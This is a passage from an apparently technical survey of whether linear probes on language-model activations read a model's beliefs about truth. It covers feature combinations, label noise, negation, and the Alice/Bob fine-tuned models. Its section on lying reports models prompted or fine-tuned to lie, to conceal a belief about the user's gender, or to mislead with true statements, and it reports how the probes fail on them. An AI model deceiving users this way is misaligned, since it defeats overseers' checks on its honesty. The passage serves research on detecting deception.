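This explanation works only if the activations contain the third entry. A linear probe can't compute the exclusive-or of two separate features, as the four corners of the square showed, so the model must already have combined them. A model has good reason to compute whether an answer fits a review, but no obvious reason to compute "Banana" exclusive-or "negative". Shah said that unpublished plots of the activations supported the explanation, and guessed that models often represent such combinations. Marks found this hard to believe and ran experiments in January 2024 to refute it.

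The experiments used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and 1,500 negated ones such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States". Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The activations came from layer 14 of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, at the final full stop. Marks fitted logistic regression on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%. With 2,400 training statements and 5,120 entries per activation, a linear probe could probably have fitted any labelling of the training set, so only the test accuracy is informative.

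On the test set, linear probes read 'starts with "Alice:"' exclusive-or 'contains "not"' almost perfectly. They did the same for every other combination Marks tried, including combinations with truth. The name could come first or last, and probes could also read the combination of "true" or "false" with "banana" or "shed" after random text. When Marks centred the negated and un-negated statements separately, a linear probe could no longer read "not" but could still read "not" combined with the name, as expected from the table.

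Marks had split the data at random, so a statement could be in the training set and its negation in the test set. That flaw can't explain the high accuracy. The two statements name the same city, but only one contains "not", so they have opposite values of the combination. A probe that had memorised a value for each city would therefore do worse on the test set.

The flaw matters more for the control experiment, in which Marks shuffled the model's weights to destroy what it had learned while keeping their overall statistics. Linear probes could still read the name and "not" in the shuffled model, but they reached at most 75% accuracy on the combination. A probe can reach 75% even if the activations don't contain the combination, because "Alice" or "not" agrees with the exclusive-or in three cases out of four. The low accuracy therefore suggests that LLaMA-2's training produced the combinations.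 However, memorised cities may have lowered the accuracy here. Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50% for truth, which Marks attributed to the split. Reruns on 10,000 random texts were meant to check this.

Others who tried it found weaker effects. One commenter combined Alice and Bob with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model, and reported (with low confidence) over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on the combination. Another found that probes on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, beat the 75% baseline only in the last layer. So the strongest version of the claim, that every model linearly represents the exclusive-or of any two features it represents, is probably false.

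### Where the combinations could come from

Shah first suggested that the combinations are useful. If a model stores two yes/no features and their exclusive-or along three separate directions, later layers can read any yes/no function of the two features with a single weighted sum. Marks replied that the combinations in the experiments seem useless, so the model would have to compute a great many in case some turned out to be useful later. Another commenter found that plausible, because a transformer's early layers have no information about what the later layers will need. Shah also noted that a model may handle negation by combining a feature with "not".

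The combinations could also be by-products. If two features take the values 0 and 1, then

a xor b = a + b − 2(a and b).

A model that stores "a and b" along a separate direction therefore lets a linear probe read the exclusive-or. Marks gave the example of the first name "Michael" and the last name "Jordan", a combination the model has an obvious use for representing. The model has no obvious use for combining "Alice" and "not", but it may compute many other features that are weakly related to having both, and a probe could add up these faint signals. Marks gave this explanation the most weight but doubted that faint signals could produce nearly perfect accuracy.

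Another suggestion in the discussion was interference. If some of the same attention heads carry both features, each feature will be represented slightly differently when the other is present. A linear probe can detect the combination from a small difference like this, as long as it is systematic.

Marks had taken the shuffled model as evidence that combinations don't arise by chance. But Roger ran random vectors through ten layers with random weights and found that linear probes could read exclusive-ors if the input contained many copies of each feature. Activations in transformers do contain such copies, though perhaps too few to produce this effect.

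*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along nearly perpendicular directions. A simplified version of the paper's argument needs only four neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of the two features by +1 or −1, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

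| Features present | Weights +, + | Weights −, − | Weights +, − | Weights −, + |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to the exclusive-or. For any two features, about a quarter of the neurons in a layer with random signs fall into each column. A linear probe can therefore read the exclusive-or of any pair, although nobody designed or trained the layer to compute it. Other features add noise, which averages out over many neurons as long as few features are present at once. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights linearly represents "a and b" for every pair, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons.

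They suggest this could explain Marks's result, and they warn that an accurate probe may be weak evidence that the model uses the feature. Both points seem right to me, but the theorem does not explain why the shuffled LLaMA-2 failed. The theorem assumes yes/no features and very wide layers, and a real model may not be wide enough for the number of features it holds.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network to compute "a and b" for every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs on at a time. Every neuron in the trained network contributed to every output, and different weights on the same neurons could give any yes/no function of two inputs, including exclusive-or. This does not show that language models compute the same way. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examined another small network, which appeared to compute 100 functions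 with 50 neurons, and found that its advantage came from an unintended mixing of its inputs and disappeared without that mixing.

Marks read these combinations from LLaMA-2's activations but did not change them to see whether the model's output changed, so the result does not show whether the model uses them.

### A feature that never changes in training

Combinations give linear probes a new way to fail on new data. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let u be +1 if the statement is about geography and −1 if it isn't. Suppose that truth moves the activation by 2t along one direction and the combination moves it by tu along another. If all of the training statements are about geography, u is always 1 and the combination tu equals t. A probe can't tell the two apart, so small weights will be in proportion to their sizes, as the last section showed. With weights of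 2 and 1, the score is

2 × 2t + 1 × tu = 4t + tu.

The score is 5t on the training topic and 3t on other topics, where u is −1. The probe still gives the right answer on those topics, but less noise is needed to flip it. If the two features were equally large, the score would fall from 2t to zero, and the probe could not distinguish true statements from false ones. If the combination were larger, the probe would label true statements on the other topics false and false ones true.

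Topic never varies in this example, so it has no correlation with truth. A researcher who checked that true and false statements were equally often about geography would find nothing wrong. Shah regarded this as an ordinary spurious correlation between truth and the combination of features. Marks accepted this but thought the problem was harder to fix, because the training data would have to vary in every feature that the model represents.

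The number of such features also matters. Suppose 100 features never change in training, and each one's combination with truth has a size of 0.2. Each feature then adds 0.04t to the training score, so together they add 4t and bring the total to 8t. If half of the features flip on new data, the score falls to 4t, and if all of them flip, it falls to zero.

Marks had expected this argument to show that the combinations could not exist, because probes often do carry over to new data. In the same experiments, a probe trained to detect truth on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's. This is probably because the combinations account for less of the variation in the model's activations than the individual features do. In LLaMA-2, "not" lay along the first principal component and the name along the third, while their combination showed up only from about the sixth onwards.

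Shah's two kinds of explanation both predict this difference. A model should devote more capacity to features it uses often, and accidental combinations should get weaker as they involve more features. Newgas found a related effect in the small network, where reading an exclusive-or takes larger weights than reading a single input. The squared published weights on four groups of neurons add up to about 267 for the exclusive-or and 46 for a single input. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights will therefore usually learn the single feature.

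But the probes in Marks's experiments did not transfer well from un-negated to negated statements. The combination of truth with "not" has a natural meaning here, which is whether the city is in the country the statement names. This matches truth on un-negated statements and is the opposite of truth on negated ones. A model needs this fact to evaluate either kind of statement, so it probably represents it strongly. Shah agreed that some combinations are useful enough to behave like basic features. The poor results on negated sentences in Herrmann and Levinstein's re-test may have the same cause.

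CCS is more likely than a labelled probe to read a combination of features, because centring removes a large single feature that the probe would otherwise read. Shah predicted that a labelled probe trained on centred "Banana" texts to detect the appended answer would get nearly every "Shed" text wrong. The reason is in the table at the start of this section, where only the third entry distinguishes the two answers among the "Banana" texts, and it has the opposite sign for "Shed" texts. Without centring, Shah expected high accuracy on both.

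### How many features there are to check

If models linearly represent combinations, a researcher is less likely to be able to list a few truth-like features and pick out the belief. Every feature of the question yields a candidate when combined with the appended answer. The candidates include truth, Alice's opinion, the topic of the text and the presence of "Banana", and all of them can reach a low loss on new pairs as well as on the training set.

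The number of combinations grows much faster if an exclusive-or can involve any number of features instead of just two. Twenty basic features give 190 pairs but 1,048,575 exclusive-ors, counting each single feature as one. A hundred features give 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ exclusive-ors.

No model can represent every such combination exactly. If a linear probe could read every yes/no function of N independent features, it could fit every labelling of the 2^N possible cases. By Cover's count, this requires an activation vector with at least 2^N − 1 entries. Twelve features need 4,095 entries and thirteen need 8,191, more than LLaMA-2's 5,120. Shah expected models to represent many pairs but few larger combinations. Even so, a list of pairs would be long, and Marks thought a method might cope with distractors like "true according to Alice" but not with arbitrary combinations of features.

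A method that takes the most prominent direction first would reach most of the accidental combinations late, if at all, so the long list is less of a problem in practice. But the method relies on prominence to find the belief, and on film reviews the banana combination was more prominent than the right answer.

Combinations also weaken the original case for linear probes. A linear probe can't multiply two features, but if the activations already contain the products of many pairs, a weighted sum of them acts as a quadratic classifier on the features. For example, when a film review is followed by "positive" or "negative", a linear probe could detect correct answers fairly well by adding up combinations such as "the review contains 'great'" with "the answer is 'positive'", one for each telling word. Marks suspected that this is how CCS succeeded on small models, which seemed too weak to understand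 the prompts. The probe would then have formed the judgement about the review itself, using products that the model had computed, perhaps by accident.

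## Do truth labels direct a linear probe to the model's belief?

Truth labels would have prevented most of the failures described so far, because features such as "Banana" have no systematic relation to the correct answer and so don't predict the labels. But labels can't keep a probe from learning a feature that matches them, as popular opinion usually does.

### What a label records

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe trained on labelled data learns to predict the labels, which match the truth only if the labeller made no mistakes. In the table below, a crowd supplies the labels, and we stipulate what the crowd and the model believe.

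| Statement | True? | Crowd's label | Does the model hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Humans have exactly five senses | no | yes | no |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | no | yes | yes |
| A certain company moved its head office last month (after the model's training) | yes | yes | no |

Suppose a training set has 970 statements like the first and ten like each of the others. A direction that tracks popular opinion matches all 1,000 labels. One that tracks truth matches 980, and so does one that tracks the model's view, though the two miss different statements.

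If an expert corrects the labels, truth matches all 1,000, popular opinion drops to 980, and the model's view stays at 980. So even perfect labels penalise a probe for tracking belief wherever the model is wrong or out of date. If the activations contain nothing that reveals the truth in those cases, a probe can fit the labels only by memorising them. The researcher could instead drop every doubtful statement and keep the 970, but then all three directions fit perfectly. To make the labels favour belief, the researcher would have to mark the Great Wall statement "yes" and the head office statement "no", which requires knowing the model's beliefs in advance.

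Levinstein and Herrmann list about a dozen properties that a probe could have tracked to score highly on their data, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community". Better data can eliminate some of these, but they argue that it can't eliminate all of them without making the statements hard to label. This seems right, because the statements people can label with confidence are mostly ones they can check and that educated people accept. Even so, one of the datasets they used includes the claim about five senses.

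A researcher can still test one rival at a time, using statements on which that rival and truth disagree.

### Ruling out topic and text likelihood

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and matching "smaller than" statements. They then tested them on Spanish translations, such as the false statement that "silla" means "neighbor". On LLaMA-2 13B and 70B, accuracy was above 95% whether they used logistic regression, class means or CCS. A feature specific to numbers could not have produced this result, so it is good evidence that some direction separates true from false statements across very different subjects. However, training on the same comparisons did not stop prominent distractors from misleading the probes of Canavan and colleagues.

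Text likelihood is a more serious alternative to belief, because language models learn by predicting text. In Marks and Tegmark's dataset of statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave each statement. In their dataset of Spanish translations, the correlation was 0.95. A probe trained on either dataset could score well by detecting how likely the text is.

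Negation reverses this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most probable country, which makes the statement false. The correlation between likelihood and truth was −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 pieces of text that were not factual statements, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These likelihood probes were accurate on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tend to be false. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models linearly represent some information about truth beyond plausibility.

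To find out whether a model uses a probe's direction, they showed it two worked examples, then a Spanish translation and the words "This statement is:". Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They added the direction to the activations at the end of each false statement, scaled so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. The effect of this change is

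(D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

If D averages −0.5 on false statements and 0.7 on true ones, and the change raises the false ones to 0.5, the effect is 1.0/1.2, or about 0.83. An effect of 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does the really true ones. They also subtracted the direction from true statements and measured the opposite effect. Here are some of the results:

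| Training statements and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, class means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Larger and smaller numbers, class means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text, class means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

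The class means for cities had a large effect on both models. This is some of the best evidence that a model uses a direction found with truth labels. Logistic regression had a much smaller effect on the 13-billion-parameter model, although its accuracy on the translations was very similar.

The last row makes it harder to interpret the result as evidence of belief. A direction learned without any factual statements changed the smaller model's answers more than the direction learned from number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because likelihood and truth agree so closely on the Spanish translations. Repeating the intervention on the negated translations, where likelihood and truth usually disagree, would test this explanation.

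These experiments also don't separate what is true from what most people believe, and a model could use either to decide whether to print "TRUE".

### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann had found a much simpler way to make a labelled probe fail when they re-tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes (see the first section). They rebuilt the probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, trained them on every topic except the one under test, and then inserted negations into some of the test statements. The ranges below cover three late layers. For the last column, they also trained on the un-negated test topic and on negated statements from the other topic in the table.

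| Test topic | Un-negated | Negated | Negated, with more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Five of the six scores on negated statements were below the 50% expected from guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were small neural networks with three hidden layers, so their result does not show that linear probes fail in this way. However, restricting the probes to linear maps would not have fixed the problem they found.

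In *The Geometry of Truth*, however, linear probes trained only on un-negated statements had similar trouble. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the problem with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic and statement type, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for un-negated statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction along which true and false statements swap places when they contain "not". For city statements, the product τp is the combination of truth and "not" from the last section. It is +1 if the city is in the country and −1 if it isn't.

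If all the training statements are un-negated, the class means give the direction t_G + t_P. Truth then contributes τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) to the score of a negated statement, by the same arithmetic as for truth and a prominent distractor. The probe therefore reverses its answers on negated statements if t_P is longer than t_G.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe on plain statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, meaning that they ranked almost every true statement below the false ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked well on both kinds of statement.

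At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G for about 10%. If we treat these shares as proportional to the squared lengths, the formula gives 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28, which predicts the reversal. At layer 12, both accounted for about 33%, so the predicted score is about zero. In later layers, t_G dominated. High accuracy on new statements of the training type therefore did not reveal the probe's failure in the early layers.

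Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two directions found there reflect a transition in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth. If they are right, the choice of layer partly explains the conflicting results. It can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, well past the middle. They also used different probes, a different model and more varied statements than the later studies, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

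### Repairing the probe with negated statements

Bürger and colleagues trained on equal numbers of un-negated and negated statements from five topics and tested on a sixth. Their classifier, TTPD, finds t_G and a direction that separates un-negated from negated statements, then runs logistic regression on the activation's positions along these two directions. TTPD is still a linear probe, because a weighted sum of the two positions is also a weighted sum of the activation's components.

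TTPD reached 93.9% accuracy on unseen topics, compared with 94.6% for ordinary logistic regression, 92.2% for class means and 84.8% for CCS. Logistic regression benefited as much as TTPD, so the improvement on negated statements came mainly from the training statements. TTPD did better than logistic regression on statements joined by "and" or "or", which neither had seen in training, and its accuracy was only a few points lower on German translations than on the English originals.

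A probe trained on truth labels can also use features outside the two directions. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, true and false city statements were still linearly separable, but a probe trained on what was left failed on other topics. City statements evidently have their own features that correlate with truth, and a probe trained only on that topic can use them.

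Adding negated statements helps because researchers know that negation is a problem and can label both versions correctly. They can't use the same method to separate the model's belief from popular opinion, because they would need labelled statements on which the model disagrees with everyone else.

### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

One way around this is to train the disagreement into the model. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. In the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the "Bob" answer depends on whether the second sentence contains a word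 such as "not" or "never". They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models.

On Alice's questions, the correct answer is the same as the answer the model is about to give, so training a probe only on these questions doesn't determine which of the two it learns to read. The two answers differ on Bob's questions, so testing the probe on those shows which one it learned.

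In the middle layers, linear probes trained on truth labels mostly kept giving the correct answer when the model answered wrongly, but in later layers they sometimes matched the model's output instead. This resembles Jayabahu's result, in which a probe trained only on prompts from allies gave correct answers for rivals in earlier layers and inverted answers at the end of the network.

Mallen and colleagues needed a way to choose a layer without looking at Bob's questions. They took the earliest layer at which the probe's advantage over chance was at least 95% of its best value on the training type of question. If the best AUROC is 0.90, for instance, they would choose the first layer that reaches 0.88. They summarised success as the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers:

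(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score against the truth of a probe trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's questions. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's questions. Logistic regression on contrast pairs did best, recovering 89% of the gap between the two. It still recovered 75% in a harder test, which used Alice's easiest questions for training and Bob's hardest for testing. Its AUROC there was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

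| Method, from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Class means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| CCS | 54% |
| Top principal component | 54% |

Results varied widely around these averages. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on judging the sentiment of reviews but only 40% on a set of science questions. When Mallen and colleagues trained the methods that don't need labels on all of the questions, including Bob's, CCS fell to 15% and the top principal component to 36%. Training on the hard questions made these methods worse, although their supposed advantage was that they could use such questions without labels.

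These are the most encouraging results for labelled probes, because they rule out the possibility that the probes only track what the model is about to output. Such a probe would be useless for catching a false answer. However, the fine-tuning had also taught each model what to answer for Alice, and Alice was always right. A probe that tracks what Alice would say would therefore get exactly the same scores as one that tracks what the model believes.

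Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's questions with Bob's wrong answers as the labels. On Alice's questions, these probes did not follow the model's output either. The activations therefore seem to carry something close to Bob's rule even when the model is answering for Alice, and the labels determine whether a linear probe reads Alice's answers or Bob's. An experiment could separate the model's own view from Alice's answers only if Alice were wrong about something the model had learned elsewhere.

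### Harder tasks and different prompts

If a probe detects belief, it should also work on statements that take more than recall to check. Poulis and colleagues built tasks in which the facts stay easy and only the number of steps needed to check a statement increases. Some statements were claims about how many cities in a list were in a given country, and others were arithmetic equations with one, two or three operations.

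Probes trained on single facts worked on negations and on two facts joined by "and", but did much worse on counting over longer lists. At layer 25, a probe trained on counting over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. One trained directly on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained usable information that the first probe missed. Probes also transferred poorly between arithmetic problems. One trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Yet a probe trained on equations with one operation averaged 0.96 on the factual statements, which again suggests that simple facts and simple sums share a direction.

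What these failures show about belief depends on what the model had worked out. If Llama 3.1 8B hasn't computed the value of (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) by the end of the equation, it may have no view on whether 13 is correct, in which case a good belief probe should perform at chance. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's answers, so they can't tell whether a probe missed a belief or the model hadn't formed one. They also note that the harder statements are longer, and length itself could affect the activations.

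The prompt affected the probes even for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with prompts that first asked "Is the following correct?" For single facts, negations and conjunctions, the directions learned from the two versions were almost perpendicular in many layers, and a probe trained on plain statements sometimes failed when the question was added. But when the prompt asked the model to evaluate correctness, probes trained on one-operation arithmetic transferred perfectly to these facts, with an average AUROC of 1.0. Asking the question may make the model form a judgement that it otherwise forms only partly or not at all. This would also fit the higher scores that Jang and colleagues found after a similar question.

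*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian and colleagues, 2025) claims an even stronger separation in its title. Poulis and colleagues group the paper with research on whether a model's own output is correct, which is a different question from whether a statement in the prompt is true. A model could represent "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true without representing whether it has just answered a question correctly.

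Perpendicular probes can all read the same feature, so the transfer scores are better evidence than perpendicular directions. They show whether a probe trained on one task gives the right answers on another. If it doesn't, the first task's labels were not enough to find a readout that works the same way across topics, which is one of the standards for belief.

### Models that lie

Lies should be a good test for a belief probe, since a model's statement and its belief disagree when it lies. Bürger and colleagues applied probes trained on simple facts to replies from Llama 3 8B Instruct in 26 role-playing scenarios. Each scenario had one version with an incentive to lie and one without. In one scenario, an estate agent who needs a sale tells a buyer that a house has no insect problem, although the prompt mentions termites.

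TTPD classified 93.8% of the clear cases correctly, compared with 90.5% for class means, 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. Logistic regression had been slightly more accurate than TTPD on unseen topics, so accuracy on simple statements did not predict which probe would do better on lies.

One of the researchers classified 49 of the model's 208 replies as unambiguous lies and 55 as unambiguously truthful, so the accuracy figures leave out half of the replies. In the termite example, the prompt gives the correct answer. A probe could succeed there by detecting that the reply contradicts the prompt, without relying on anything the model had concluded for itself.

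Cooney tested lie detectors on a much wider range of 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The prompts used instructions, pressure or role-play to get the models to give wrong answers to trivia questions that they answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Detection was better on more capable models. But the strongest single-layer probe on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models tested, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of only 0.91.

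These probes learned from different labels. The Apollo probe trained on partial factual statements, each paired with both an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be deceptive, and the label recorded the instruction. Another probe read the activation where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. Cooney tried both linear probes and small neural networks and chose whichever did best on validation data.

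On the models from the first section that Cooney had fine-tuned to hide their beliefs, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 and the follow-up probe's from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the drop came from the threshold's position, since the AUROC of both probes fell only to 0.75. Fine-tuning wasn't the whole cause either, because the Apollo probe was already near chance when Cooney prompted ordinary models to conceal a belief about the user's gender. The follow-up probe still scored 0.85 in that test.

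Cooney trained the gender models to believe that the user is male, or that the user is female, and to deny having any such belief. These models come unusually close to the case that truth labels can't supply, because the belief need not be true and there is no popular opinion about an anonymous user's gender that a probe could detect instead. One of the models used the feminine form when translating the user's sentence into French, so the belief affected its behaviour outside direct questions. Testing a truth probe on the statement "the user is female" in such a model would be more direct than asking whether a denial is a lie.

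Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false. For example, a model playing an estate agent might say that the last inspection found no termites, when that inspection took place before the termites arrived. A probe that reads the model's belief about that sentence should classify it as true.

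## Do more flexible or more restricted probes find something different?

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, which failed on negated statements, were small neural networks, while many of the probes that later did better were linear. The linear limit may not explain the improvement, because those studies also used different models, layers and training statements. A fair experiment would change only the probe, training each one on the same labelled activations and testing it on items where truth and a known distractor give different answers. If a neural network's outputs matched the distractor on items where a linear probe's matched the truth, the linear limit would be helping to select truth.

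None of the closest published experiments compares linear probes with more flexible ones on questions where a language model's output differs from the truth. Mallen and colleagues came near, using models that answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. They trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's, but all of the probes were linear.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* has nearly the right design but uses artificial data. Each item combines two numbers, a core feature that matches the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that is no more reliable but up to 64 times as large. The researchers trained different classifiers on the same 3,200 items and tested them on 900 others, which covered all combinations of the two features. Linear classifiers stayed close to the best possible balance between the features. Networks with nonlinear units relied too heavily on the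 shortcut, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

This seems to favour linear probes, but the advantage of linear classifiers on these artificial data may not carry over to truth probes. Each artificial item has 100 entries, but they contain only the two features, so a linear classifier has only two useful weights to fit to 3,200 noisy labels. The labels then largely determine the weights, and making a feature 64 times as large makes its best weight 1/64 as large. Truth probes often have more weights than training statements, so the labels constrain the weights less and the sizes of the features can matter much more.

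### A classifier with three hidden layers

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the network from Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). It passes an activation through hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and ends in a sigmoid. For activations with 4,096 entries, it has about 1.09 million weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on 6,084 statements about six topics, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% on OPT-6.7B and 83% on Llama 2 7B. When Azaria and Mitchell prompted OPT-6.7B to judge the statements, giving it a few labelled examples, its accuracy was only about 54%.

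To check for memorising, they shuffled the labels and trained the network again. Its accuracy on the training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%, and they concluded that it lacked the capacity to overfit completely. The drop doesn't show that. Each training set had at most 5,472 statements, and by Cover's count even a linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost every labelling of that many points in general position. The network can reproduce anything a linear probe does. It probably failed to fit the shuffled labels because it was trained for only five passes over the data. A probe's architecture limits how much it can memorise, but how much it does memorise also depends on how it is trained.

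Azaria and Mitchell also tried their classifier on a handful of sentences for which likelihood was a poor guide to truth. OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a much higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", but the classifier scored the first 0.03 and the second 0.62. So a flexible probe can score a true sentence above a false one even when the model gives the false one a higher probability. However, they did not train a linear probe on the same activations.

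### Rewording the statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, did compare the two. They used ten models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, one of which was Azaria and Mitchell's. They reworded the statements in five ways:

- adding between one and five typos
- inserting stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters
- negating the statement, which reverses its label
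- changing the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have")
- translating it into French or Spanish

For each version, they trained both a linear probe and Azaria and Mitchell's network, then tested them on other statements from the same version. They also asked the models directly whether the statements were correct. To summarise the results, they plotted AUROC against perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds the text, and fitted a line. A more negative slope means that the probe gets worse faster as the wording becomes stranger. The slopes are only comparable within one model and dataset. Here are some of them, with MMLU being a set of exam questions:

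| Model | Azaria and Mitchell's statements, linear | Same, network | MMLU, linear | Same, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −1.13 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −1.89 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −3.35 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 7B | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

On the first dataset, both probes started at an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B and then declined at almost the same rate. (The main text of *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* swaps the two slopes given in its tables.) Across all 32 combinations of dataset and Llama or OLMo model, the linear probe had the flatter slope in 19, the network had it in 11, and the two tied in two. Only three differences are more than twice their combined standard error. The linear probe had the flatter slope in all three, but one comes from the smallest Llama,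 whose AUROC was only 0.59 before any rewording.

These counts leave out the two Gemma models, whose linear probes had a slope of exactly 0.00 in seven of eight cases. Haller and colleagues don't explain this. A probe that performed at chance on every version would also have a slope of zero, so the zero slopes are not good evidence of robustness.

Linear probes therefore held up about as well as the network, perhaps slightly better. But since each version had its own probes, the slopes measure how much information about truth a probe can still read, not which feature it selects. If rewording had only moved that information into a form that a linear probe can't read, the network should have held up better. Both got worse, so the restriction to linear probes probably didn't cause the decline. The model may instead have encoded less information about whether a garbled statement was true. When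 asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B also did worse as the wording became stranger, with a slope of −0.64 on the first dataset.

Negation was an exception, since neither probe lost accuracy on negated statements when it had also trained on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann's networks therefore probably failed because of their training statements, not their hidden layers.

### Taking a trained probe to new wording

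In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on 800 texts, made by pairing each of 400 textbook-style medical exam questions with one right and one wrong answer. Without retraining the probes, they tested them on 100 other questions, both in the original style and rewritten as patients' questions, clinical notes or slangy posts. In each of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they compared three kinds of probe at the same layer: logistic regression, class means and a network with one hidden layer.

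The network's AUROC was only 0.037 higher than logistic regression's on average, and the difference was within the margin of error in 15 of 16 combinations of model and style. This is unsurprising, because all four models' activations have more than 2,000 entries, so logistic regression could already fit any labelling of 800 texts. The hidden layer could not improve on that fit.

Class means, the most restricted probe, transferred best. It lost 0.075 AUROC on average in the rewritten styles, while logistic regression lost 0.095. On clinical notes, the hardest style, class means scored 0.070 higher than logistic regression. Mishra and colleagues suggest that logistic regression had adapted too closely to textbook prose. Class means also did better on the lies that Bürger and colleagues collected, and about as well on Bob's hard questions. None of these comparisons tested the probes against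 a prominent distractor, where class means should be weakest.

### Fewer choices and more dependence on size

In the earlier model, an activation has two entries, αt for truth and βs for a distractor, with α = 1 and β = 3. We train three linear probes on the same activations. Two use truth labels and the third uses none. We then test them on items where t and s disagree. The table shows which feature each probe follows.

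| Training items on which the features agree | Logistic regression | Class means | Top principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Truth | Truth | Distractor |
| 60% | Truth | Distractor | Distractor |
| 100% | Distractor | Distractor | Distractor |

In the middle row, t and s have a correlation of 0.2. The earlier formula for class means gives a true item on which the features disagree a score proportional to 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −0.8, so the probe classifies it as false. The probe misclassifies 40% of its own training items, and nothing in the method corrects these errors.

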